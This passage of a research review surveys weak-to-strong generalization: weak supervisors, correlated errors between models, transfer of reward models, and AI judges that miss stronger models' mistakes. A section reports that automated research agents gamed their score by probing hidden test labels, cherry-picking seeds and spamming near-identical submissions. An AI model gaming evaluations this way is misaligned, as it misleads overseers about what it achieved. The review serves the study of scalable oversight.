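| B | 2 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

Without gold labels, a developer cannot tell the two worlds apart. The inputs, the supervisors' labels, their disagreements with each other and the students' predictions are the same in both, and the misfit is 1 in every row. Training more students on any mixture of the labels would not reveal which world it is, so any rule for predicting whether supervisor 1 will help must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

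The table also shows that the gain is a poor guide to choosing between supervisors. In world A, supervisor 1 has the negative gain, but its student is much better than supervisor 2's (4.25 against 8.25). The gain is useful for deciding whether to use the student or keep using the supervisor directly.

A developer who doesn't know which supervisor is better can average their labels. The student then learns z, and its error is 2.25 in both worlds. The best possible mixture gives five-eighths of the weight to the better supervisor and lowers the error to 2.00. Not knowing which supervisor is better therefore adds 0.25 to the error, and no method without gold labels can guarantee a smaller increase.

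### How many gold labels it takes

The missing information is small. For any supervisor with labels g and a student with predictions s, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \overline{g^2} - \overline{s^2} - 2\,\overline{f\,(g-s)}$$

where f is the truth and the bars are averages over inputs. Unlabelled data is enough for the first two terms, so gold labels are needed only for the last. For supervisor 1 the first two terms are 6 and 5, and g − s is v. The average of f times v is +1 in world A and −1 in world B, which gives gains of −1 and +3. A developer who knew that these were the only two possibilities could settle the matter with one error-free gold label, because f times v is always positive in world A and always negative in world B.

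Real cases need more gold labels. The number needed to tell whether a gain is positive grows with the noise in the labels and with the inverse square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number. In Li and Cai's simulations, checking the signs of many gains at once took 100 to 110 gold labels when all the gains depended on the same missing quantity, whether there were 2 gains or 256. When each gain depended on a different quantity, the number rose from 175 for 2 gains to 749 for 256.

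Choosing how to weight m supervisors has a similar cost. With n gold labels, the student's expected error exceeds that of the best weighting by at most

$$\frac{v_0^2\,(m-1)}{n}$$

where v₀² is an upper limit on the mean square of the gold labels. If labels lie between −1 and 1 and there are five supervisors, 400 gold labels keep the expected excess below 0.01. The size of the student doesn't appear in the formula, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a very large model. But the labels have to come from the inputs that matter, and a random sample may miss rare kinds of input altogether.

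These results hold for squared error and for one linear learner, with settings fixed in advance, that learns from every supervisor in the same way. Training only the last layer of a frozen network fits that description, but ordinary fine-tuning fits it only approximately, when the model's internal features barely change. All the simulations used synthetic data. These limitations weaken the impossibility result less than the label counts, because a more complicated student gives no obvious way to tell the two worlds apart.

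### Students that can represent every mistake

A large language model can represent far more than a linear learner, including, probably, most of its supervisor's mistakes. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analyse this less hopeful case. In their model, pretraining has taught the student several ways of answering, such as different personas. The supervisor knows which one the developer wants but answers less accurately. When the supervisor's errors are systematic, ordinary fine-tuning leaves the student with an error of at least

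$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_0^2$$

Here b_w² is the supervisor's squared bias, b₀² is the student's squared bias before training, and η sets how strongly training keeps the student near its starting point. The full bound has a third term, which is never negative. The student copies the supervisor's bias in full when η is zero and hardly learns the task when η is very large. If both models are biased, no value of η removes the error.

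This result is compatible with that of Charikar and colleagues, although the two appear to conflict. The student in this model can represent everything its supervisor does, so it inherits all of the supervisor's systematic error, and the misfit-gain formula does not guarantee any improvement. The remaining disagreement is about which model better describes fine-tuning in practice.

Somerstep and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on answers that small models had written in the voice of a pirate and that were often incorrect. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Both students picked up the voice, but their content scores fell well below their scores before the training, and the drop was larger with worse supervisors. On mathematics, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak models' solutions often made it substantially worse.

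Their remedy is to have the strong model rewrite the labels. They put some of the weak model's answers into its prompt as examples, ask it to answer the remaining questions, and fine-tune it on those answers. The strong model picks up the style from the examples but draws the facts from its own knowledge. With Mistral-7B as supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as student, the student scored 7.07 for content and 7.85 for style on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Passing the labels through an intermediate model, as Burns and colleagues did in chess, gave 3.12 and 7.87. A stand-in for the confidence loss used by Burns and colleagues, which mixed in the strong model's own answers, gave 7.18 and 3.57, so the student stayed accurate but mostly failed to learn the style.

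The remedy works only if the strong model is already capable of answering correctly and can infer from flawed examples what the developer wants. In mathematics, it improved GPT-3.5-Turbo but had limited benefit for GPT-4o-mini.

### Errors that training can remove

A student that can represent its supervisor's errors may still avoid some of them through regularisation, which means anything that stops a model from fitting every detail of its data, such as a penalty on large weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a supervisor and student that are both linear models with such a penalty. If the supervisor's penalty is too weak, the supervisor fits noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth some of that noise away. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above its best value, the student never outperforms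 the supervisor.

They also find two ways a student can outperform its supervisor even when the supervisor hasn't fitted noise. First, a student whose penalty suits the task better, perhaps because of better pretraining, can outperform even an optimally tuned supervisor. Second, when a task has an easy part and a hard part, the student can learn the easy part from the labels and keep what it knows about the hard part from pretraining.

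A model closer to real fine-tuning gives some support to the hope that weak labels merely bring out knowledge the student already has. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses two-layer networks whose features change during training. In this model, pretraining has narrowed the feature needed for the task to a small set of directions, and the supervisor's outputs let the student find the right one. The number of examples needed depends on the size of that set, not the size of the whole input. But the analysis does not guarantee that the student will do better than the supervisor, because the supervisor's errors limit how closely the student can match the right direction.

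A related question is whether a student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as data grows. A scaling law describes how quickly error falls with more data. If error is proportional to n^(−0.25), where n is the amount of data, then 16 times as much data halves the error. If it is proportional to n^(−0.5), the same increase cuts the error to a quarter. An earlier analysis of linear regression without regularisation found that learning from a supervisor's labels could reduce error but never improve the exponent.

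Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show that regularisation changes this. The answer depends on how well the supervisor was tuned:

- If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student can't improve the exponent.
- If it is badly tuned and its errors come mainly from fitting noise, a student of the right size with the right penalty can always improve the exponent.
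- If it is badly tuned and its errors come mainly from systematic bias, the student can improve the exponent only in some settings.

In some cases the student reaches the best possible exponent even though the supervisor's error never falls to zero, however much data it gets. These results concern regression on fixed random features, which is very different from language models. Still, together with Moniri and Hassani's results, they suggest that a large gain may reflect the supervisor's poor training more than the student's ability to overcome the supervisor's mistakes. A developer who tunes the supervisor carefully may see the gain shrink without ending up with a worse student. The worry with human supervisors is that their shared misconceptions are systematic, unlike careless slips, which resemble noise.

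### Similar models make similar mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* provides the best evidence for language models that something besides the supervisor's accuracy matters. The researchers paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion), making 12 pairs, and used 15 tasks. Before training a student on a task, they measured how much its mistakes overlapped with the supervisor's.

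Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree most of the time anyway. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. The study's measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

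If half of each model's mistakes fall on the same questions, the models are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, and the formula gives (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. It gives 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers, and on multiple-choice questions it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

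The more similar the supervisor and student were, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since a supervisor that is far more accurate than the student is bound to differ from it and has more to teach. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, and similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% before the adjustment. Similarity therefore predicts some of the improvement that accuracy doesn't, but much less than it seemed to before the adjustment. The study can't show that dissimilarity causes the improvement, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

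Similarity also affects how models judge answers. The researchers had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). Choosing a judge from a different developer therefore does not rule out favouritism.

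The problem may get worse as models improve. The researchers sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the overlap expected by chance at their accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. The study is from 2025 and used multiple-choice tests, so it is uncertain how far the trend extends to current models and open-ended work.

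When one model checks another, the overlap between their mistakes can matter as much as the checker's accuracy. Suppose the generator and the checker would each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and the checker misses an error whenever it would have answered that question wrongly too. If their mistakes are independent, the checker misses a tenth of the generator's errors. If half of their mistakes coincide, it misses half, although its accuracy is still 90%. Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to if they all make the same mistakes. A real checker may do better than this, since spotting an error can be easier than avoiding one, but finding out requires testing it on the generator's actual mistakes, because its accuracy at answering questions doesn't measure how well it spots them.

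## Whether students trained on weak labels hold up on new data and larger models

Most of the experiments so far test a student on held-out examples from the same dataset as its training examples. This detects a student that has only memorised its training examples. It can't show whether the student has learned the intended criterion or only patterns that happen to predict the right label in that dataset, because the held-out examples contain the same patterns.

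It is easy to check whether a student chooses replies by length. Le and colleagues report that the preferred reply is the longer one in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a dataset of paired replies labelled for responsible behaviour. A student that always chose the shorter reply would be right about 66% of the time on a held-out split without having learned anything about responsible behaviour. The same rule would score about 57% on Anthropic Harmless, another dataset for teaching models to avoid harm.

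Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different results: a trained student stays accurate on new data, a training method works when used to train a new student on a new task, or a method developed on small models works on much larger ones. Evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

### Reward models on other preference datasets

Le and colleagues tested whether trained students stay accurate on new data. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The datasets in each group share a broad aim but differ in many other ways. For example, prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful. People chose the preferred replies in those two datasets, while GPT-4 rated the replies in UltraFeedback.

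For each dataset, Le and colleagues followed the procedure of Burns and colleagues to train a student as a reward model, which scores each reply separately and prefers the one with the higher score. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion. Each student was tested on its own dataset and, zero-shot, on the other two in the same group, meaning that no examples from those two were used to train the supervisor, produce the labels or tune the student. The two pairs of models and six datasets gave 12 in-domain and 24 out-of-domain results for each training method, all averaged over three runs.

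They report PGR and raw gain on the dataset that supplied the training data, and add two measures for new datasets:

- **Out-of-domain gain** is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on a new dataset.
- **Net transfer score** is the out-of-domain gain minus any loss on the original dataset. The loss is the amount by which the student falls below its supervisor there, or zero if it doesn't.

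For example, Le and colleagues trained the Llama student on HelpSteer3 with the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues. On HelpSteer3, the supervisor scored 74.03% and the student 71.91%, a raw gain of −2.12. On Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 52.96% and the student 61.02%, an out-of-domain gain of 8.06. The net transfer score is 8.06 − 2.12 = 5.94.

The deduction matters more for SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons for each possible label and the weak model chooses between them. In the same setting, SEAM had an even higher out-of-domain gain, 9.95, but the student's accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell sharply to 58.36%. SEAM's net transfer score was −5.72.

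Le and colleagues cite the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss as one example of a misleading PGR. The ceiling model in this table learned from PKU-SafeRLHF's gold labels.

| Test set | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (in-domain) | 87.97 | 89.20 | 88.05 | +1.23 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 63.58 | 63.19 | 64.53 | −0.39 |
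| RAIL | 81.50 | 83.04 | 81.50 | +1.54 |

The in-domain PGR of 1,537.5% is misleading on its own, because the supervisor and ceiling differ by only 0.08 points, the equivalent of one of the 1,222 test pairs. The student gained only about a point on its own dataset. On Anthropic Harmless, it did slightly worse than its supervisor, but the loss is smaller than the variation between runs, so it isn't good evidence that training did any harm. SEAM's PGR in the same setting was even higher, about 4,200%, although its student scored 8.49 points below the supervisor on Anthropic Harmless.

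For ordinary training on weak labels, Le and colleagues' full results are more encouraging than their conclusion that success on the original dataset can hide failure elsewhere. These students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 out-of-domain tests, tied in one and lost the other by 0.04 points. On their original datasets, they won only 9 of 12 tests. Training with the confidence loss was less reliable, and those students did worse than their supervisors in 5 out-of-domain tests.

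However, a student can beat its supervisor and still be a poor judge of helpfulness when the supervisor is also out of its domain. The Llama supervisor trained on HelpSteer3 scored 52.96% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would score 50%. A student that scored eight points higher would still be well below the 72.64% that the same strong model scored when trained on Anthropic Helpful's own gold labels.

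Most of the accuracy the students lost on new datasets came from applying preferences learned on one dataset to another, which would happen even with a perfect supervisor. On their own datasets, the students from ordinary training averaged 1.01 points below a strong model trained on gold labels. On new datasets, they averaged 6.37 points below a strong model trained on the new dataset's gold labels. A strong model trained on the original dataset's gold labels also fell 5.22 points below that baseline, so the weak labels account for only the remaining 1.15 points. More varied training data would probably help a developer with this problem more than a better supervisor would.

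### Keeping the student close to its pretrained state

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset pushes a student's internal features towards that dataset and away from more general ones. Their remedy, representation anchoring, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\,\overline{(h-h_0)^2}$$

Here h stands for the student's final-layer activations on a reply, and h₀ for those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model on the same reply. The bar means an average over tokens and activations. The weight λ was 0.0001, and larger values generally made results worse because they kept the student from learning the task. Anchoring made training about 14% slower in one typical run, but it does not slow the student once it is trained.

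With anchoring, the part of the out-of-domain shortfall due to weak labels fell from 1.15 points to 0.23. The other 5.22 points remained. The Llama student trained on UltraFeedback improved most clearly on Anthropic Helpful, where its out-of-domain gain rose from 0.60 to 4.41. Simpler ways of limiting fine-tuning, such as stopping early, helped less in the settings where Le and colleagues tried them. Penalizing changes to the model's weights, instead of its activations, came closer to matching anchoring. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the weight penalty produced a larger gain than anchoring on UltraFeedback (9.03 against 7.93) but a smaller one on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19).

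Anchoring failed for the Qwen student that learned from HelpSteer3 and was tested on Anthropic Helpful. The student scored 56.82% and its supervisor 59.43%, for a net transfer score of −2.61. Ordinary training did better, at 59.39%, and changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't solve the problem. The strong model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels also did worse than the weak supervisor, at 58.40%, so weak labels can't be the main cause. The strong model seems capable of the task, since the SEAM student scored 67.63% on Anthropic Helpful, although it lost more than 11 points on HelpSteer3. Learning HelpSteer3's preferences well seems to interfere with judging Anthropic Helpful's, so handling the weak labels more carefully wouldn't fix the problem.

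Skill at reasoning may carry over better than preferences do. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model specialised in mathematics supervised a larger student. The student wrote its own solutions and learned from the probabilities the small model assigned to each token. Although the training used only mathematics, the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.9 to 54.4, above the small model's 51.8. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, its score fell from 26.3 to 25.9. A modified version of the method reached 56.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 27.0 on IFBench. The improvement in science is too large to be noise, but the changes on IFBench could be noise.

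An in-domain test can also be too pessimistic. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), smaller models helped to pretrain larger ones. Every smaller teacher made a student of 8 billion parameters worse at predicting text like its training data, but weaker teachers generally improved students' predictions of other kinds of text and their accuracy on downstream tasks.

### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

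In the experiments by Le and colleagues, the supervisor labels familiar data and the student is then tested on new data. Real supervisors may instead have to label data unlike what they were trained on, as when a radiologist who learned on one type of scanner labels images from another. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They tested the student on the same kind of data it had learned from, so any loss in performance came from the labels rather than from a change in the student's data.

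The first test repeated the image experiment from Burns and colleagues, in which AlexNet supervises a DINO network. On ordinary photographs, the supervisor scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling model 74.5%, a PGR of about 61%. In the next test, the same supervisor labeled photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways, such as blur, frost or noise. For 11 of the 19, the student was worse than its supervisor.

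This is a real failure, but a fairly mild one in extreme conditions. In all 11 cases the supervisor labelled fewer than a quarter of the images correctly, and in the set-up for which Jeon and colleagues give full accuracies, the student never lost more than two points. Tests with naturally occurring changes are more informative:

| Images and what changed | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
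| Wildlife photographs, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, new time periods | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

Only the satellite student did worse than its supervisor, but all three were a long way below the ceiling. Average PGR was 1.8%.

Students held up better on language tasks than on image tasks. With ordinary training, they beat their supervisors in every text and preference experiment, though sometimes by less than half a point. When a supervisor trained on helpfulness labelled data about harmlessness, PGR was 21.8%, almost the same as the 23.3% from a supervisor trained on harmlessness. This comparison favors the helpfulness-trained supervisor, because its student had three times as many training examples. Still, the evidence that students can end up worse than their supervisors comes from image experiments.

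Weak supervision can fail when the supervisor's training data and the data it labels contain the same kinds of examples in different proportions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of cows, which usually appear in pastures, and camels, which usually appear in deserts. A model may learn the background instead of the animal. In the paper's regression model, a student with enough weak labels always outperforms its supervisor if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the data it labels. If their shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results on image benchmarks across ten pairs of models.

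Jeon and colleagues' own remedy uses several supervisors. Supervisors trained with different random seeds had similar accuracy on familiar data but varied much more on unfamiliar data, so it pays to find out which ones still work. Their method, called RAVEN, gives the student a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as its label:

$$\text{label}(x) = \sum_i \theta_i\, f_i(x), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1$$

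The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, with the supervisors weighted equally. It then trains on all the examples, and each step updates both the student and the supervisor weights θ, giving more weight to supervisors whose predictions match the student's.

With three supervisors, average accuracy on the three image collections rose to 52.0%, compared with 46.8% for one supervisor and 49.7% for three with equal weights. The average ceiling was 84.1%. On Amazon reviews by unfamiliar customers, a Llama student reached 71.1%, compared with 68.6% under ordinary training and a ceiling of 72.2%.

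The student usually gave most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it never saw a gold label. This is compatible with Li and Cai's proof that unlabelled data can't always reveal which supervisor is better, because RAVEN depends on an extra assumption. Jeon and colleagues explain why it works by assuming that the supervisors' average prediction is similar to the best supervisor's. If most of the supervisors shared a mistake, the student would first learn that mistake and then give more weight to the supervisors that made it. The main experiments don't test this much, because the supervisors differ only in their random seeds. Jeon and colleagues also tried supervisors with different architectures or training data, and RAVEN still beat the alternatives, but its average PGR was only about 10%.

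### Moving a training method to a new task

A method can be useful on a new task even if no student trained with it would be. The best evidence on this comes from the automated researchers that Wen and colleagues built at Anthropic and described in April 2026. Nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, looked for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. There were three testbeds, each with an in-domain and an out-of-domain test:

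| Task | Training and in-domain test | Out-of-domain test |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which chat reply is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Decide whether a mathematics solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K problems | AIME 2024 and 2025 problems |
| Decide whether a program is correct | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

The agents developed their methods on the chat data. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods on it, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Both PGR figures cover the in-domain and out-of-domain tests together.

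Part of the agents' lead may be luck, because unlimited submissions let them choose methods by their scores on the test set. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter summary of the work, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was still about twice the human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the judgments the strong model made before any training, which were much poorer for code.

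Wen and colleagues trained new students for each task. The 0.94 is therefore good evidence that the method works on mathematics, but it doesn't show that a student trained to judge chat replies could also judge proofs.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with supervision, none of which the researchers had predicted. They extracted hidden labels for the five test examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score went up. One agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. On code, agents wrote unit tests and ran the programs. They also grouped programs by the model that had written them, because some models' programs were more often correct.

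Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Preventing them was harder, because capping submissions worked only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and carried on.

Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also scored well on the out-of-domain problems. A test on new data exposes this kind of shortcut only if the new data lacks the pattern that the shortcut exploits. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several domains and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

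This behaviour also occurs outside Anthropic's set-up. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about similar experiments at Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that decided its hidden score was mostly noise. The agent then made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

### Moving a method to larger models

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about helpful chat replies. The best configuration raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

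Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had a PGR of 0.78 on the original models, while the best method had 0.97. It treats each weak label as evidence of uncertain quality and combines it with the strong model's own preference to estimate the probability of the true label. A student trained on these estimates then helps to revise them. On the production data, the preferences of Sonnet 4's base model were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. The trial is a reason for caution about applying methods to larger models, but it doesn't show whether the best method would have worked on Sonnet 4.

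A later project had more success with a smaller increase in model size. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The methods kept their benefits on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and when Chen and colleagues let them optimise just one, the result did not generalise. The project had no weak supervisor, so it shows only that training methods can still work on modestly larger models.

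How well weak labels work for larger students may also depend on the model family. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students of various sizes on multiple-choice questions and measured how much of the improvement from gold labels the students recovered with weak labels. They measured improvement from the student's score before training, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's score. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 supervisor, recovery fell from 91% for a student of the same size to 48% at 7 billion parameters and 12% at 13 billion. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervisor, recovery stayed between 71% and 87% for students of up to 14 billion. The ratio of student size to supervisor size can't explain the difference, since it was larger for Qwen3.

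Filtering the labels removed most of the decline. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. Recovery for the largest OLMo2 student rose from 12% to 96%, and every other student recovered at least 93%. They trained the filter on gold labels from one multiple-choice benchmark, and it also worked on others. It became less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Even with a filter trained on chess, the larger OLMo2 students recovered less than 80% on chess puzzles. A developer using this method on a much larger student therefore needs gold labels from a similar task, and should check the filter again whenever the task changes.

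## How a judge's errors change as the judged model gets stronger

A judge that did well on one model's answers can do much worse on a stronger model's, even if the judge hasn't changed. Accuracy alone can hide the decline. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either of two models. The weaker model is right 30% of the time, and the judge rejects 80% of its wrong answers. The stronger model is right 80% of the time, but the judge rejects only 50% of its wrong answers. The judge's accuracy is still almost the same, 83% on the weaker model's answers and 82% on the stronger model's.

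| Out of 100 answers | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 27 of 30 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 56 of 70 | 10 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 82% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 70% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 66% | 88% |
| That share minus the generator's own accuracy | +36 points | +8 points |

The judge's accuracy barely changes because wrong answers make up 70% of the weak generator's output but only 20% of the strong one's. Missing half of the strong generator's wrong answers therefore lowers accuracy by only 10 percentage points.

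Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the figure in the last row verifier gain, the improvement a user would get by asking the generator for new answers until the judge accepts one. Most of the drop from 36 points to 8 occurs because a generator that is usually right leaves less to improve. Even if the judge had still rejected 80% of wrong answers, the gain would have been only 15 points.

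The user in this example gets fewer mistakes, since the judge lets through 10 wrong answers per 100 instead of 14. But if someone relies on the judge to catch a rare and serious mistake, the judge now has a 50% chance of missing it.

### Fifteen models judging one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this decline using GPT-4o and 14 open language models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, each serving as both generator and judge. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 in reasoning from text. Each generator answered every problem 64 times. The judges read eight of these answers per problem, half of them correct where possible, and had no answer key. They reasoned about each answer before giving a verdict.

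On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subject areas. The judges did much better on correct answers. Most accepted more than 70% of them even from weak generators, and nearly all from the strongest.

A strong generator fails mainly on hard problems, so the decline in rejection rates could have come from the difficulty of the problems rather than the strength of the generators. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues measured rejection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per problem from each generator.

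Zhou and colleagues think strong generators' errors are harder to spot because fewer of them are self-contradictions, elementary mistakes or missing conclusions. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It wrote that the sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. A judge can reject this answer because it contradicts itself, without knowing that the right answer is 13/18. A stronger generator is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for the three kinds of flaw, which became rarer as generators got stronger.

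Problem difficulty, measured by how often the 15 models solved each problem, had a different effect. As problems got harder, judges accepted correct answers less often, but their rejection of wrong answers showed no consistent trend. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. For example, GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 to a probability puzzle because it had calculated 1/5. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

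A judge's own problem-solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose steadily with it (correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off. In one group of these problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points, so being able to solve a problem apparently doesn't guarantee that a judge will detect errors in another model's answer.

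On hard reasoning questions, the judges did worse than a coin toss. This can happen when a judge compares the generator's answer with its own and there are few options. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts the half of wrong answers that match its own, so its balanced accuracy is 25%.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with a 235-billion-parameter model and with two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem first. They also tried two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. The decline appeared every time, though it seemed milder with the reasoning judges.

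A better judge also didn't help much with strong generators. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter strong generators' mathematics solutions, and neither raised the share of correct ones by more than about 10 percentage points. Filtering helped weaker generators more. On one set of 181 problems, filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o narrowed Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Some of this difference in benefit would occur even if the judge got no worse as generators got stronger, as in the example of verifier gain above.

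These models are now well behind the best available, so the exact rates are out of date, but the pattern also appeared in a later generation. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked individual steps in difficult mathematics solutions. All three found errors more easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors.

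### When a new threshold is enough

A judge that accepts more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may be giving every answer a higher score. Suppose a judge gives a weak generator's correct answers scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and its wrong answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. With a threshold of 6, the judge accepts four of the five correct answers and one of the five wrong ones. If a stronger generator writes more polished answers and every score rises by two, the same threshold accepts all five correct answers and three of the wrong ones. The judge's AUC stays the same, and raising the threshold to 8 restores the original error rates.

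*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared how 19 reward models scored solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B to 500 competition mathematics problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often than from the smaller one. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as chance would produce.

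The judges in *Variation in Verification* gave verdicts rather than scores, so the results can't fully separate the two explanations. They also accepted a slightly higher share of correct answers when the generator was stronger, which suggests that greater leniency explains at least part of the change. Iyengar's evidence is narrower, covering only two generators from one family and one kind of problem, and it doesn't show that a new threshold would fix a judge whose rejection rate had fallen to 17%. Setting the threshold also requires correctly labelled answers from the new generator, so a developer can't do it in advance.

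Unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar took programs that 17 models wrote for the same coding problems, treated the original tests as the judge, and used a more thorough set of tests as the gold labels. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The models' ranking by ability almost exactly matched their ranking by false-positive rate (a correlation of 0.97). Persuasive writing can't sway unit tests, so it isn't needed for this effect. A stronger model's faulty program may handle the usual cases correctly and fail on an unusual one that the original tests leave out.

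### The shelf life of a fine-tuned judge

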